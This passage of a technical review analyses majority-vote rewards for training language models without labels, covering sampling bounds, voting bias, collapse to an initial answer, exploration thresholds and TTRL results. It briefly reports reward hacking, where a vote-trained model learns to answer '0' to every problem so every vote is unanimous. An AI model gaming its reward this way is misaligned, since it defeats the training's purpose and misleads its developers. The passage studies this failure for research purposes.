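*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves the bound by comparing the mode with one rival answer at a time. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the mode, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score per sample is at least $\delta$, and the rival ties or beats the mode only if the total score is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent bounded random variables falls far from its expected value, shows that this happens with probability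 at most $e^{-G\delta^2/2}$. Adding these probabilities for all $M-1$ rivals gives the bound.

To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, it is therefore enough to draw

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{M-1}{\varepsilon}$$

samples. The square comes from a race between the lead and the noise. The mode's expected lead over the runner-up grows as $G\delta$, while random fluctuations in that lead grow as $\sqrt{G}$, so the lead stands out only once $G$ is well above $1/\delta^2$. No cleverer analysis can remove the square. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, proved that with $1/\delta^2$ samples or fewer there are cases in which voting fails with constant probability, even though the correct answer is the mode. A judge that could recognise the correct answer would need only about $1/\delta$ samples, since one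 correct sample would be enough.

The table works through two questions with two possible answers each. Ties are broken at random.

| | Wide margin | Narrow margin |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.525 and 0.475 |
| Margin $\delta$ | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Chance that 16 samples pick the less likely answer | 5% | 42% |
| Upper bound on that chance | 28% | 98% |
| Samples needed for a 5% error | about 15 | about 1,080 |
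| Samples that the bound asks for | 38 | about 2,400 |

The bound is loose, but it correctly describes how the number of samples needed grows as the margin shrinks. If the margin is eight times smaller, the bound requires 64 times as many samples. A training group of 16 samples is large enough for the first question, but its most frequent answer to the second is little more reliable than a coin toss.

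These calculations assume independent samples. Fresh random draws from one model on one question are independent, even if the model strongly tends towards a particular mistake. That tendency is part of the answer distribution, so it changes which answer is the mode.

### Certificates for a majority vote

In practice nobody knows the margin in advance. *Certified Self-Consistency* therefore proposes a stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, that decides after each sample whether the evidence is sufficient. It works like a series of fair bets. Before each new sample, the program notes the current leader and the runner-up and bets part of an imaginary stake of 1 that the leader will do better. If the leader were in fact no more probable than the runner-up, the stake would not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reached 20 would be at most 5%. A second stake tests the leader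 against all remaining answers combined. The program stops when both stakes reach $1/\varepsilon$. The expected number of samples is roughly

$$\frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

or about 37 for the wide margin above and 2,400 for the narrow one, at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

The certificate guarantees, with the stated confidence, that the returned answer is the mode, but not that it is true.

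### Scattered errors and shared errors

A correct answer can win a vote with less than half the probability if the wrong answers are spread out. If it has 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each, the correct answer is the mode, with a margin of 0.20. If the correct answer to a second question has 40% but one wrong answer has the other 60%, voting favours the wrong answer, even though the model is right more often on this question than on the first.

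| Chance that the correct answer wins | 1 sample | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% correct, errors scattered over seven answers | 30% | 69% | 97% |
| 40% correct, all errors the same | 40% | 21% | 5% |

Scattered errors also make the vote's error rate fall faster than the margin alone suggests. For large groups, it falls exponentially at a rate of $-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\big)$ per sample. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, point out that this exceeds the simple bound's rate of $\delta^2/2$ when the wrong answers are scattered. In the first row, the two rates are 0.055 and 0.020.

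### Sampling variation and bias

Wang, Wang and colleagues separate the two errors exactly for questions with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the mode is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the chance that the majority answer in a group differs from the mode. The chance $U$ that the majority answer is wrong is then

$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

They call $B$ population-majority bias and $V$ finite-rollout variation (a rollout is a sample). When the mode is right, $U = V$, and the error falls exponentially as the group grows. When the mode is wrong, $U = 1 - V$, and the error rises towards one. The correct answer can then win only through sampling noise, as in the 21% of groups of 16 in the table above. Across a set of questions with margins bounded away from zero, the share of wrong majority answers approaches the share of questions with a wrong mode as the group grows, so it can approach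 zero only if every mode is right.

The bias also cannot be detected from the samples alone. Suppose a model answers 12 in 60% of samples and 15 in the rest. Voting selects 12, whether the correct answer is 12 or 15. The samples look the same either way, so no quantity computed only from them, such as the vote share, the margin, the entropy or a softmax weight, can show which answer is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues accordingly use the vote share in their training method only as a sign of how stable the vote is.

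Li and Long reach the same conclusion for any number of answers. They define a signed margin, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the most frequent answer is wrong falls to zero exponentially fast if the margin is positive, and the chance that it is correct falls to zero just as fast if the margin is negative. Agreement therefore shows that the result is stable, but labels are needed to measure how often stable results are correct.

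Labelled calibration means running the voting procedure on questions with known answers and computing an upper limit on its error rate for similar questions. With 659 labelled GSM8K problems, Li and Long certified an error of at most 10.9% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, at 95% confidence. The measured error on the other half of the benchmark was 3.9%. With 250 labelled problems from MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH collection), the limit was 47.0% and the measured error was 29.6%. The limit applies to the average over many questions, so it can't be used to identify which questions have a wrong majority answer.

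### How often majorities are wrong

The majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found a sharp rise in wrong majorities across mathematics benchmarks ranging from MATH-500 to the harder competition problems of AIME 2024. In Li and Long's tests, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer was wrong on about 4% of GSM8K problems with five samples and on 28.4% of MATH-500 problems with nine. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that the same model's majority answer was wrong on between 56% and 76% of AIME problems, depending on the prompt and the set of problems. These results come from different set-ups, but the differences between the benchmarks are far too large for that to explain.

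When gpt-4.1-mini's most frequent answer to a MATH-500 problem was wrong, the correct answer usually appeared in none of its nine samples. The model gave the correct answer at least once but a wrong answer more often on 6.6% of all problems. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, had nearly the same figures, with wrong majorities on 27.2% of problems and outvoted correct answers on 6.6%. A better way of counting the answers could help only on the problems where a correct answer was outvoted.

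The size of a majority only partly indicates whether its answer is correct. Ding analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three OpenAI models, with 50 samples per question. Half of the questions came from AIME and half from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rank correlation between the majority's vote share and its correctness was positive for every model and benchmark, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was lower on GPQA Diamond than on AIME in every comparison. Wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are only four options, and Ding found that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions.

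*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew at least 64 samples from two smaller models for each of the same 198 science questions. The table gives the error rates for the strongest majorities in both studies.

| Model on GPQA Diamond | Votes counted as strong agreement | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano (Ding) | at least 80% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, direct prompt (Ding) | at least 80% | 36% to 43% |
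| gpt-4.1-mini, asked to reason step by step (Ding) | at least 80% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 (Ding) | at least 80% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Bahuguna) | highest-agreement group | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B (Bahuguna) | highest-agreement group | 71.4% |

The largest OpenAI model tested was also the most consistent. Its average vote share was 0.89, against 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini on the same questions, but its majority answers were correct slightly less often (48% against 52%). In a repeat with 48 questions and recorded model versions, the vote shares were the same and the two models were equally accurate. Higher consistency therefore does not guarantee more accurate majority answers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

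Llama-3-8B's strongest majorities were correct less often than its weakest ones. Bahuguna has no explanation for this, and the group with the strongest majorities was small, with only 21 of the 151 questions reserved for the confirmatory test. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, by as much as 47 percentage points on a single question. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, because a few questions gained a great deal. Even when voting improves average accuracy, a vote reward can therefore push the model toward wrong answers on many questions.

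Using larger models may not solve the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes experiments by Tan and colleagues in which errors that recur in all fifteen samples stayed as common or became more common as models grew. Semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting ordinary errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.46 at detecting the recurring ones. The training method also affects whether agreement is a sign of accuracy. In *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026), majority answers with stronger agreement were more accurate after one training method (rising from 60% to 89%) but less accurate after another (falling from 53% to 43%).

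Agents, which search or use other tools over several steps, have a further source of shared errors. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. A question counted as consistent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. Between 5.5% and 10% of questions, depending on the model, were consistent but wrong. Voting over three runs added at most two percentage points of accuracy. Mehta attributes this small gain to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a mistaken path.

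On the 36 hardest questions, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were graded wrong. About 30% of those 52 were grading errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul", which leaves roughly 36 real failures. Mehta defined hard questions as those that the four models mostly got wrong, so a high error rate among them partly follows from that definition. Over all questions, consistent tasks were 82% to 87% correct.

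### What a softer vote can repair

A softer vote temperature reduces the effect of sampling variation. Suppose a group of 16 splits 9 to 7 on the narrow question above, where the two answers have probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475. The hard majority reward gives 1 to the nine and 0 to the seven, although the less likely answer leads in 42% of groups. The frequency reward gives 0.56 and 0.44. If the training program only subtracts the mean, the advantages are one eighth as large as under the hard majority reward, so an accidental lead does less damage. Over many groups, the average frequency reward is 0.05 higher for the more likely answer, which matches the difference between the two probabilities. The average hard majority reward is 0.16 higher, and this gap widens as the group grows. Standard GRPO cancels the benefit of the softer reward when there are only two answers, as in the earlier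 5-to-3 vote.

Bias remains at every temperature. On the question where the correct answer has 40% probability and a single wrong answer has 60%, with groups of 16, the hard majority reward gives the wrong answer an average of 0.79 and the correct answer 0.21. The frequency reward gives them 0.60 and 0.40. Without the division, the softer reward produces smaller steps, but on average they still move the model toward the wrong answer. The smaller steps also slow learning on questions where a narrow majority is right.

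Compared with the hard majority reward, a softer vote without the division gives wide leads more influence and narrow leads less. That helps if wide leads are more often correct, as they were on average in all of Ding's comparisons. It would hurt a model like Llama-3-8B on GPQA Diamond, where the widest leads were the least reliable. A researcher can find out which case applies from a labelled sample of similar questions, but not from the votes alone.

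## Mathematical models of repeated training on one question

During training, each update changes the answers counted in the next vote. To track this feedback exactly, researchers study a learner much simpler than a language model. It chooses from a fixed list of $n$ answers to a single question and has one adjustable score for each answer.

### One adjustable score per answer

The scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ determine the answer probabilities through a softmax, $p_a = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If answer $a$ has vote share $f_a$ and its samples have advantage $A_a$, a policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes its score by

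$$\Delta z_a = \eta\, f_a A_a$$

For the group with 7, 4, 3 and 2 votes, the hard majority reward without dividing by the standard deviation changes the four scores by 0.246, −0.109, −0.082 and −0.055 times $\eta$. The three losing answers have the same advantage, but the runner-up's score falls most because it has the most samples of the three.

A less probable answer wins some groups by luck. Averaged over all possible groups, however, the most probable answer gains on every other answer under any reward that rises with the vote count. To see why, write the change as a sum of transfers between pairs of answers:

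$$f_a A_a = \frac{1}{s}\sum_b f_a f_b\,(R_a - R_b)$$

Here $R_a$ is the reward of answer $a$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, or 1 if there is no division by the standard deviation. The most probable answer is $i$, and $j$ is any other answer.

1. Pair each possible group with the group in which $i$ and $j$ exchange their vote counts. The transfer between them has the same size in both groups and goes to whichever has more votes. The group in which $i$ has more votes is the likelier of the two, so on average $i$ gains from $j$.
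2. Both answers also exchange score with each third answer $k$. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, added up all the ways of assigning three vote counts to $i$, $j$ and $k$ under the hard majority reward. They proved that $i$ does at least as well against $k$ as $j$ does, on average.

The second step extends to other rewards. For three vote counts, the sum splits into two parts, one for the reward difference between the highest and middle counts and one for the difference between the middle and lowest. The first part is a positive multiple of the sum that Hwang and colleagues worked out, and the second has no negative terms. The result therefore holds for the softmax vote reward at every positive vote temperature, with or without the division, for groups of at least three samples.

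The vote temperature still changes the speed and noise of training. For two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, groups of eight and no division, the hard majority reward widens the score gap by $0.153\eta$ per step on average, with a standard deviation of $0.404\eta$. The frequency reward, a softer vote, widens it by $0.063\eta$ on average, with a standard deviation of $0.114\eta$. The softer vote therefore reduces the speed by about 59% and the noise by about 72%.

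Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove a more general result about the average process, which replaces each random update with its expected value. If the training rule treats all answers alike, the order of their probabilities never changes. Before a less probable answer could overtake a more probable one, the two would have to become equally probable. From then on, the rule would change both by the same amount, so neither could move ahead.

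Any reward that depends only on vote counts applies the same rule to every answer. The argument therefore also covers FREIA, which can reward a minority answer more than the majority answer. Under the average process, FREIA can narrow the gap between a correct minority answer and a wrong leading answer, but it cannot put the correct answer ahead. In this simple model, a vote reward can correct a wrong leading answer only through chance in sampling.

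### Convergence to the initial majority answer

He and colleagues state the best-known result of this kind, which they call sharpening. They start from the hard majority reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised this objective after one vote, the majority answer's probability would change from $p$ to

$$p^{*} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

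Each round multiplies the rewarded answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with an initial probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97 over four rounds. Actual training takes one gradient step per vote, which moves the probability only part of the way to these values.

The theorem assumes majority stability, meaning that every group has the same majority answer from the first step to the last, and effective learning, meaning that this answer's probability rises at every step. He and colleagues conclude that the probability converges to one and that the total probability of all other answers shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. In the limit, the responses that reach the majority answer keep their original probabilities relative to each other, so the model can still reach that answer through varied reasoning.

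The first assumption already includes much of the conclusion, because it rules out a change in which answer is most probable. The second is too weak to guarantee the stated rate, because a probability that rises by ever smaller amounts can level off below one. The stated rate applies when each round of training reaches its optimum, and progress is slower when rounds stop short of it.

The theorem also depends on which model the penalty measures distance from. He and colleagues use the current model, so the reference moves along with training. If the reference stays fixed at the original model, the reward multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ only once. *Certified Self-Consistency* describes this as an exponential tilt of the answer distribution toward its mode. With $\beta = 1$, the answer that started at 0.40 would then stop at 0.64. But with $\beta = 0.04$, the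 value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, so a penalty of that size would not prevent collapse.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on 25 MATH-500 problems, one problem at a time. They rewarded the model's confidence in its own responses rather than using votes. After 100 passes, the greedy answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer. This agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence about voting because the experiment used only 25 problems and a different reward.

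Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) give a shorter version of the argument in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, which introduces CoVo, a reward based on the steps of the model's reasoning. According to their proposition on why the hard majority reward fails, gradient ascent on this reward drives the probability of $y^*$, the model's initially most probable answer, to one. If $y^*$ is wrong, the reward keeps rising while the model gets worse, which they call reward hacking. They summarise majority voting as maximising $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, the log probability of $y^*$.

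Under the proposition, the mode wins regardless of group size. This is true of the average process, but with groups of eight or sixteen samples, a close runner-up often wins the vote, and a few such wins early in training can make it the new mode.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

Many training recipes add a term that keeps the answers varied, usually with a strength that researchers find by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang calculate the strength needed. They begin with a version of the frequency reward, in which a sample earns the probability that another sample agrees with it, and add a pull toward equal probabilities:

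$$\frac{dz_a}{dt} = p_a\Big(p_a - \sum_b p_b^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_a\Big)$$

The first term is the average update from voting, and $c$ is the strength of the exploration. The outcome falls into one of three regimes:

| Exploration strength | With ten answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $c < \frac{1}{n}$ | below 0.10 | The initial leader comes to dominate from almost any start |
| $\frac{1}{n} < c < \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$ | 0.10 to 0.28 | The outcome depends on the start |
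| $c > \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$ | above 0.28 | All answers become equally likely |

Both boundaries come from one equation. If the leader has probability $M$ and the other answers share the rest equally, the two terms balance when

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side equals $1/n$ when all answers are equally likely and peaks at $n/(4(n-1))$ when the leader has half the probability. When $c$ is between these two values, the equation has two solutions. With ten answers and $c = 0.15$, they are $M = 0.16$ and $M = 0.84$. A leader that starts above 16% moves to 84%, and one that starts below 16% falls back to 10%. Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration early in training, before the leader has gained much probability. A strength of 0.18 is enough when the leader has 20% of the probability, but 0.23 is needed when it has 30%.

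The hard majority reward requires much more exploration than the agreement reward. With ten answers and groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang found its two boundaries at 0.363 and 0.766, compared with 0.0875 and 0.243 for the agreement reward in groups of the same size. They computed the hard reward's boundaries by summing exactly over all possible votes, for policies in which one answer is the most likely and the others are equally likely.

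A softmax vote reward with sharpening exponent $\alpha = 2$ also needs more exploration than the frequency reward. For very large groups, the same balance of terms gives a lower boundary of $\alpha/n$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $n = 10$ answers, the boundaries are 0.20 and about 0.63. A softer vote therefore needs less exploration to prevent collapse.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation again removes most of the softer vote's advantage if it applies to the vote but not to the exploration term. It multiplies the upper boundary by 2.07 for the hard majority reward and by 6.55 for the agreement reward, which brings both to about 1.59.

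In this model, raising the sampling temperature delays collapse but does not count as exploration, because it does not make the probabilities more equal again once they diverge. The probabilities depend on the scores divided by the temperature, so a higher temperature flattens the starting distribution and makes each update change it less. The learning rate does not move the boundaries either, as long as the exploration term is part of the same training objective.

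### A bonus for rare answers

Hwang and Hwang also analyse a bonus of $-\log f_a$, which is the opposite of the log-share reward and is larger for rarer answers. The coefficient $c_b$ sets the bonus's strength. A program can add the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, or to the advantage afterwards.

Near collapse, most groups are unanimous and give no update. Those that do usually contain $G-1$ samples of the leading answer and one other sample. The leading samples earn 1 for matching the majority, while the odd one earns a larger bonus. The two bonuses differ by $c_b \log(G-1)$, so the odd sample comes out ahead only if

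$$c_b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

If the bonus is added after the division, it has to offset a larger vote term. In a group with one dissenting answer, the vote rewards have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, about 0.33 for groups of eight, so the division triples the majority's lead and the bonus needs a coefficient about three times as large. If the model still gives varied answers, the coefficient needs to be only about two to three times what it would be if the bonus were added before the division.

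| Coefficient needed | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the division | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.291 | 0.241 |
| After the division, varied free-form answers | 1.375 | 0.938 | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| After the division, near collapse | 1.554 | 1.526 | 1.674 | 1.946 |

Hwang and Hwang first tested these thresholds on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model answered each of 64 ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark with a single letter. They trained it at about 0.8 and 1.2 times the predicted threshold, with group sizes from 8 to 64. All the runs at the lower strength collapsed, and none at the higher strength did.

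They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on free-form answers to 128 MATH-500 problems, using groups of eight answers. They used the labels to select problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of its readable answers were the same.

Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the eligible problems had collapsed after 200 steps. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 1.9% in all six runs, while adding it after the division had almost no effect (62% to 77%). Hwang and Hwang varied the coefficient and found one threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 and the other between 1.2 and 1.8. The predicted values, 0.514 and 1.375, lie within these ranges.

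The bonus preserved variety, so more problems kept a correct answer among their samples. Pass@32 was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it. But the bonus also eliminated nearly all of the gain in single-sample accuracy. Pass@1 rose from 35.4% before training to 48.1% without the bonus, but only to 36.5% with it.

The variety is useful only if something can pick out the correct answers. When a separately trained scoring model chose among 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6% for the one trained without it. The untrained model reached 60.3% with the same scorer. Training did not raise majority-vote accuracy on these deliberately difficult problems, so the comparison may differ on problems where voting helps.

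Preventing collapse also does not correct a wrong leading answer. A pull toward equal probabilities and a bonus for rare answers both treat all answers alike, so their order by probability stays the same in the average process. Hwang and Hwang conclude that correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes between answers, such as one from an outside checker.

### How early chance decides between close answers

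Hwang and colleagues study the random process itself, under the hard majority reward and without exploration. When two answers start close together, the first few groups can put either one ahead, and further training then widens whatever lead exists. For small steps, they prove that the runner-up wins with probability

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

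Here $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two scores, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Phi^{c}(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The constant $\bar\sigma$ is the total noise of the votes, with early noise weighted most because training has more time to amplify it. The square root comes from adding independent random steps. Each has a size proportional to $\eta$, and about $1/\eta$ of them matter, so their total is of order $\eta\sqrt{1/\eta} = \sqrt{\eta}$.

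Hwang and colleagues illustrate the law with a ten-option question on which options B and D start almost equally likely. With groups of eight and a step size of $\eta = 0.02$, the runner-up wins 30% of the simulated runs, as the formula predicts. A standard normal variable exceeds 0.52 with probability 30%, so the leader's initial gap is about half the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. Cutting the step size to a quarter halves the noise and lowers the runner-up's chance to about 15%. Quadrupling the step size raises that chance to about 40%.

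Hwang and colleagues define lock-in as one answer reaching a fixed high probability, which they set at 95% in their experiments with language models. In 90% of 4,000 simulated runs, the leading answer last changed long before the typical run locked in. When they continued some of the language-model runs for 300 steps, the leading answer did not change on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in.

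The same formula shows how a softer vote affects these accidents. With two answers, the frequency reward equals the hard majority reward multiplied by the winner's lead in vote share, apart from a constant that cancels in the advantage. Without the division, $\bar\sigma$ for groups of eight is 0.49 under the hard majority reward and 0.22 under the frequency reward. If the leader starts at 50.9% and $\eta = 0.02$, a runner-up has a 30% chance under the hard majority reward and a 12% chance under the frequency reward.

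Part of this difference comes from the frequency reward's smaller steps. If its learning rate is 2.5 times as high, so that small gaps grow equally fast under both rewards, the runner-up's chance is 23%. With GRPO's division, a start that gives the runner-up a 30% chance under the hard majority reward gives it a 26% chance under the frequency reward. This 4-point difference comes entirely from tied votes, which the hard majority reward breaks at random.

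Reducing the risk that chance overturns the initial leading answer helps only if that answer is correct. On 113 of the 500 questions that Hwang and colleagues selected for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was correct. On those questions, an early vote that the runner-up won by chance would improve the model.

### Shared parameters and predictions made before training

A language model's answers share parameters, so an update that lowers the score of option F also moves the scores of B and D, possibly by different amounts. Hwang and colleagues call this *spillover*. Less likely answers tend to lose votes as training proceeds, and the leading answer whose score depends more on the same parameters as theirs also loses score.

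In the simple model, the boundary between starting probabilities that favour one leading answer and those that favour the other is an exact tie. In a network, spillover can move this boundary away from the tie, so an answer can start slightly ahead and still be expected to lose. The proof that training preserves the order of answers therefore does not apply to networks, even for a single question.

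Hwang and colleagues measured the size of the shift by computing how strongly an update to each of the ten letter scores would move every other letter score. They then simulated the votes and updates with these measurements held fixed, and recorded the predicted chance of each outcome before training began. The tests used 500 MMLU-Pro questions for each of three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, usually training on one question at a time.

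Hwang and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The simulation scored between 0.117 and 0.159 in the main single-question comparisons. A logistic regression on the starting probabilities scored 0.057 to 0.084 higher, which is worse, even though they fitted it to outcomes from the same runs. These comparisons left out runs whose outcome the simulation predicted with near certainty.

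The stated probabilities were less reliable than the question ranking. They were too extreme for the two smaller models and not extreme enough for Qwen2.5-7B. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the probabilities are calibrated.

On runs with two clear leading answers, a formula that includes spillover did nearly as well as the simulation, with a Brier score about 0.002 worse. A formula without spillover scored 0.055 to 0.128 worse than the simulation, and it needed a step size 12 to 40 times larger than the real one to fit the outcomes. This is good evidence that spillover, and not just sampling noise, determines which answer wins in many of these runs.

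The formula assumes that only two answers compete. A check before training flagged 0.5% to 14% of the evaluated runs, depending on the setting, as likely to break this assumption. In flagged runs with at least three close answer letters, a third letter won 31% to 61% of the time.

### What single-token models leave out

Each answer in the lock-in experiments is a single letter, and a program can read its probability directly from the language model. With free-form answers, training also changes reasoning steps that correct and incorrect solutions share. Rewarding a wrong answer can therefore strengthen steps that also lead to the correct one, and a mathematical model with one score per answer cannot represent this effect.

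Free-form problems also have no fixed list of answers. New answers can appear during training, and responses can become too long or lose the required format. In some of Hwang and Hwang's free-form runs, fewer responses ended in a readable answer as training went on. Their collapse thresholds still matched the predictions in that setting, but nobody has yet tested the lock-in law there.

The lock-in model also assumes that one score's influence on another stays constant throughout training. In the experiments, this influence grew late in the runs, and questions locked in sooner than predicted. The analysis leaves out momentum, limits on update size, and penalties for moving away from the original model.

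Training on many questions at once adds influences that a one-question model leaves out. In Hwang and Hwang's single-letter test, most questions settled on the same letter, and some that had already collapsed later switched to another letter. Zhang, Yao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model learns to answer "0" to every mathematics problem, so every vote is unanimous regardless of what the model initially preferred on each question.

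## Training experiments with the all-or-nothing majority reward

In the one-question models, the hard majority reward mostly makes a learner more certain of the answer it already prefers. Language models trained on many questions often improve by more than this effect would produce. The improvement usually lasts on small sets of questions, but on large sets most runs eventually collapse, and the model's sampled answers agree on wrong answers.

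### TTRL's design and results

Zuo and colleagues call their method TTRL, for test-time reinforcement learning. They trained a model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, using the hard majority reward, and then measured its accuracy on the same questions. The model wrote 64 responses to each question. All 64 counted in the vote, but the GRPO update used only 32 of them to save computation. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, with 10 passes over MATH-500, 30 over AMC (a competition easier than AIME) and 80 over the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

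The table gives pass@1 before and after training, in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
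| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

All six models improved on all three mathematics benchmarks. The changes on GPQA Diamond were much smaller, which fits the earlier finding that agreement predicts correctness less well on four-option science questions. Zuo and colleagues' headline improvement of 211% is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's relative gain on AIME. The absolute gain was 27 percentage points, or about eight more problems out of 30 in a typical attempt. Among other models, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been through long training in reasoning, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME, while Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8% to zero.

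Majority answers also improved. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites TTRL's result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where maj@64 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The accuracy gap between voting and a single sample shrank from about 20 points before training to about 2 points after.

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the gold reward, using the correct answers to the test questions. They regard this as the upper limit for any method that trains on those questions. The vote-trained model's accuracy stayed close to the gold-trained model's throughout training.

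Their explanation for this success relies on *reward accuracy*, the share of samples whose vote reward equals the gold reward. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of problems, yet reward accuracy was 92%. The most frequent answer received only 16.6% of the votes on average, so most samples gave some other wrong answer and earned 0 under both rewards. Reward accuracy makes the vote reward look better than it is because it mostly counts those zeros, even though the samples that earned a 1 were wrong on most problems.

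### Scores on questions used for training

TTRL trains the model on the test questions themselves, though without the answer key. Its scores therefore measure how well the method can answer one fixed set of questions, rather than how well the model will do on new questions of the same kind, as a benchmark score normally would. These scores are useful to someone who has such a set and enough compute for dozens of passes over it.

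Comparisons with conventionally trained models can therefore mislead. Under greedy decoding, the TTRL version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, which used about 3.1 million labelled examples, scored 16.7%. But TTRL made 80 passes over those 30 problems, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison seems unfair because the set-ups differ.

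Their transfer test better shows how the method affects accuracy on new questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others, where accuracy also rose substantially. At least part of the improvement was therefore not specific to the training questions.

### Improvement followed by collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues kept the training and test questions separate in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from earlier AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. Each training step used 16 questions, with 32 responses to each. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

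With every training set, pass@1 peaked at about twice the untrained model's. On MATH and the older AIME problems, the vote reward matched the gold reward's peak within statistical error. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with the gold reward, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the accuracy the gold reward eventually reached, and then fell sharply. At 16 questions per step, the decline began after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, less than one pass through DAPO, so repeated practice on the same questions can't explain it. Training on MATH also ended in collapse, but only after more than two passes.

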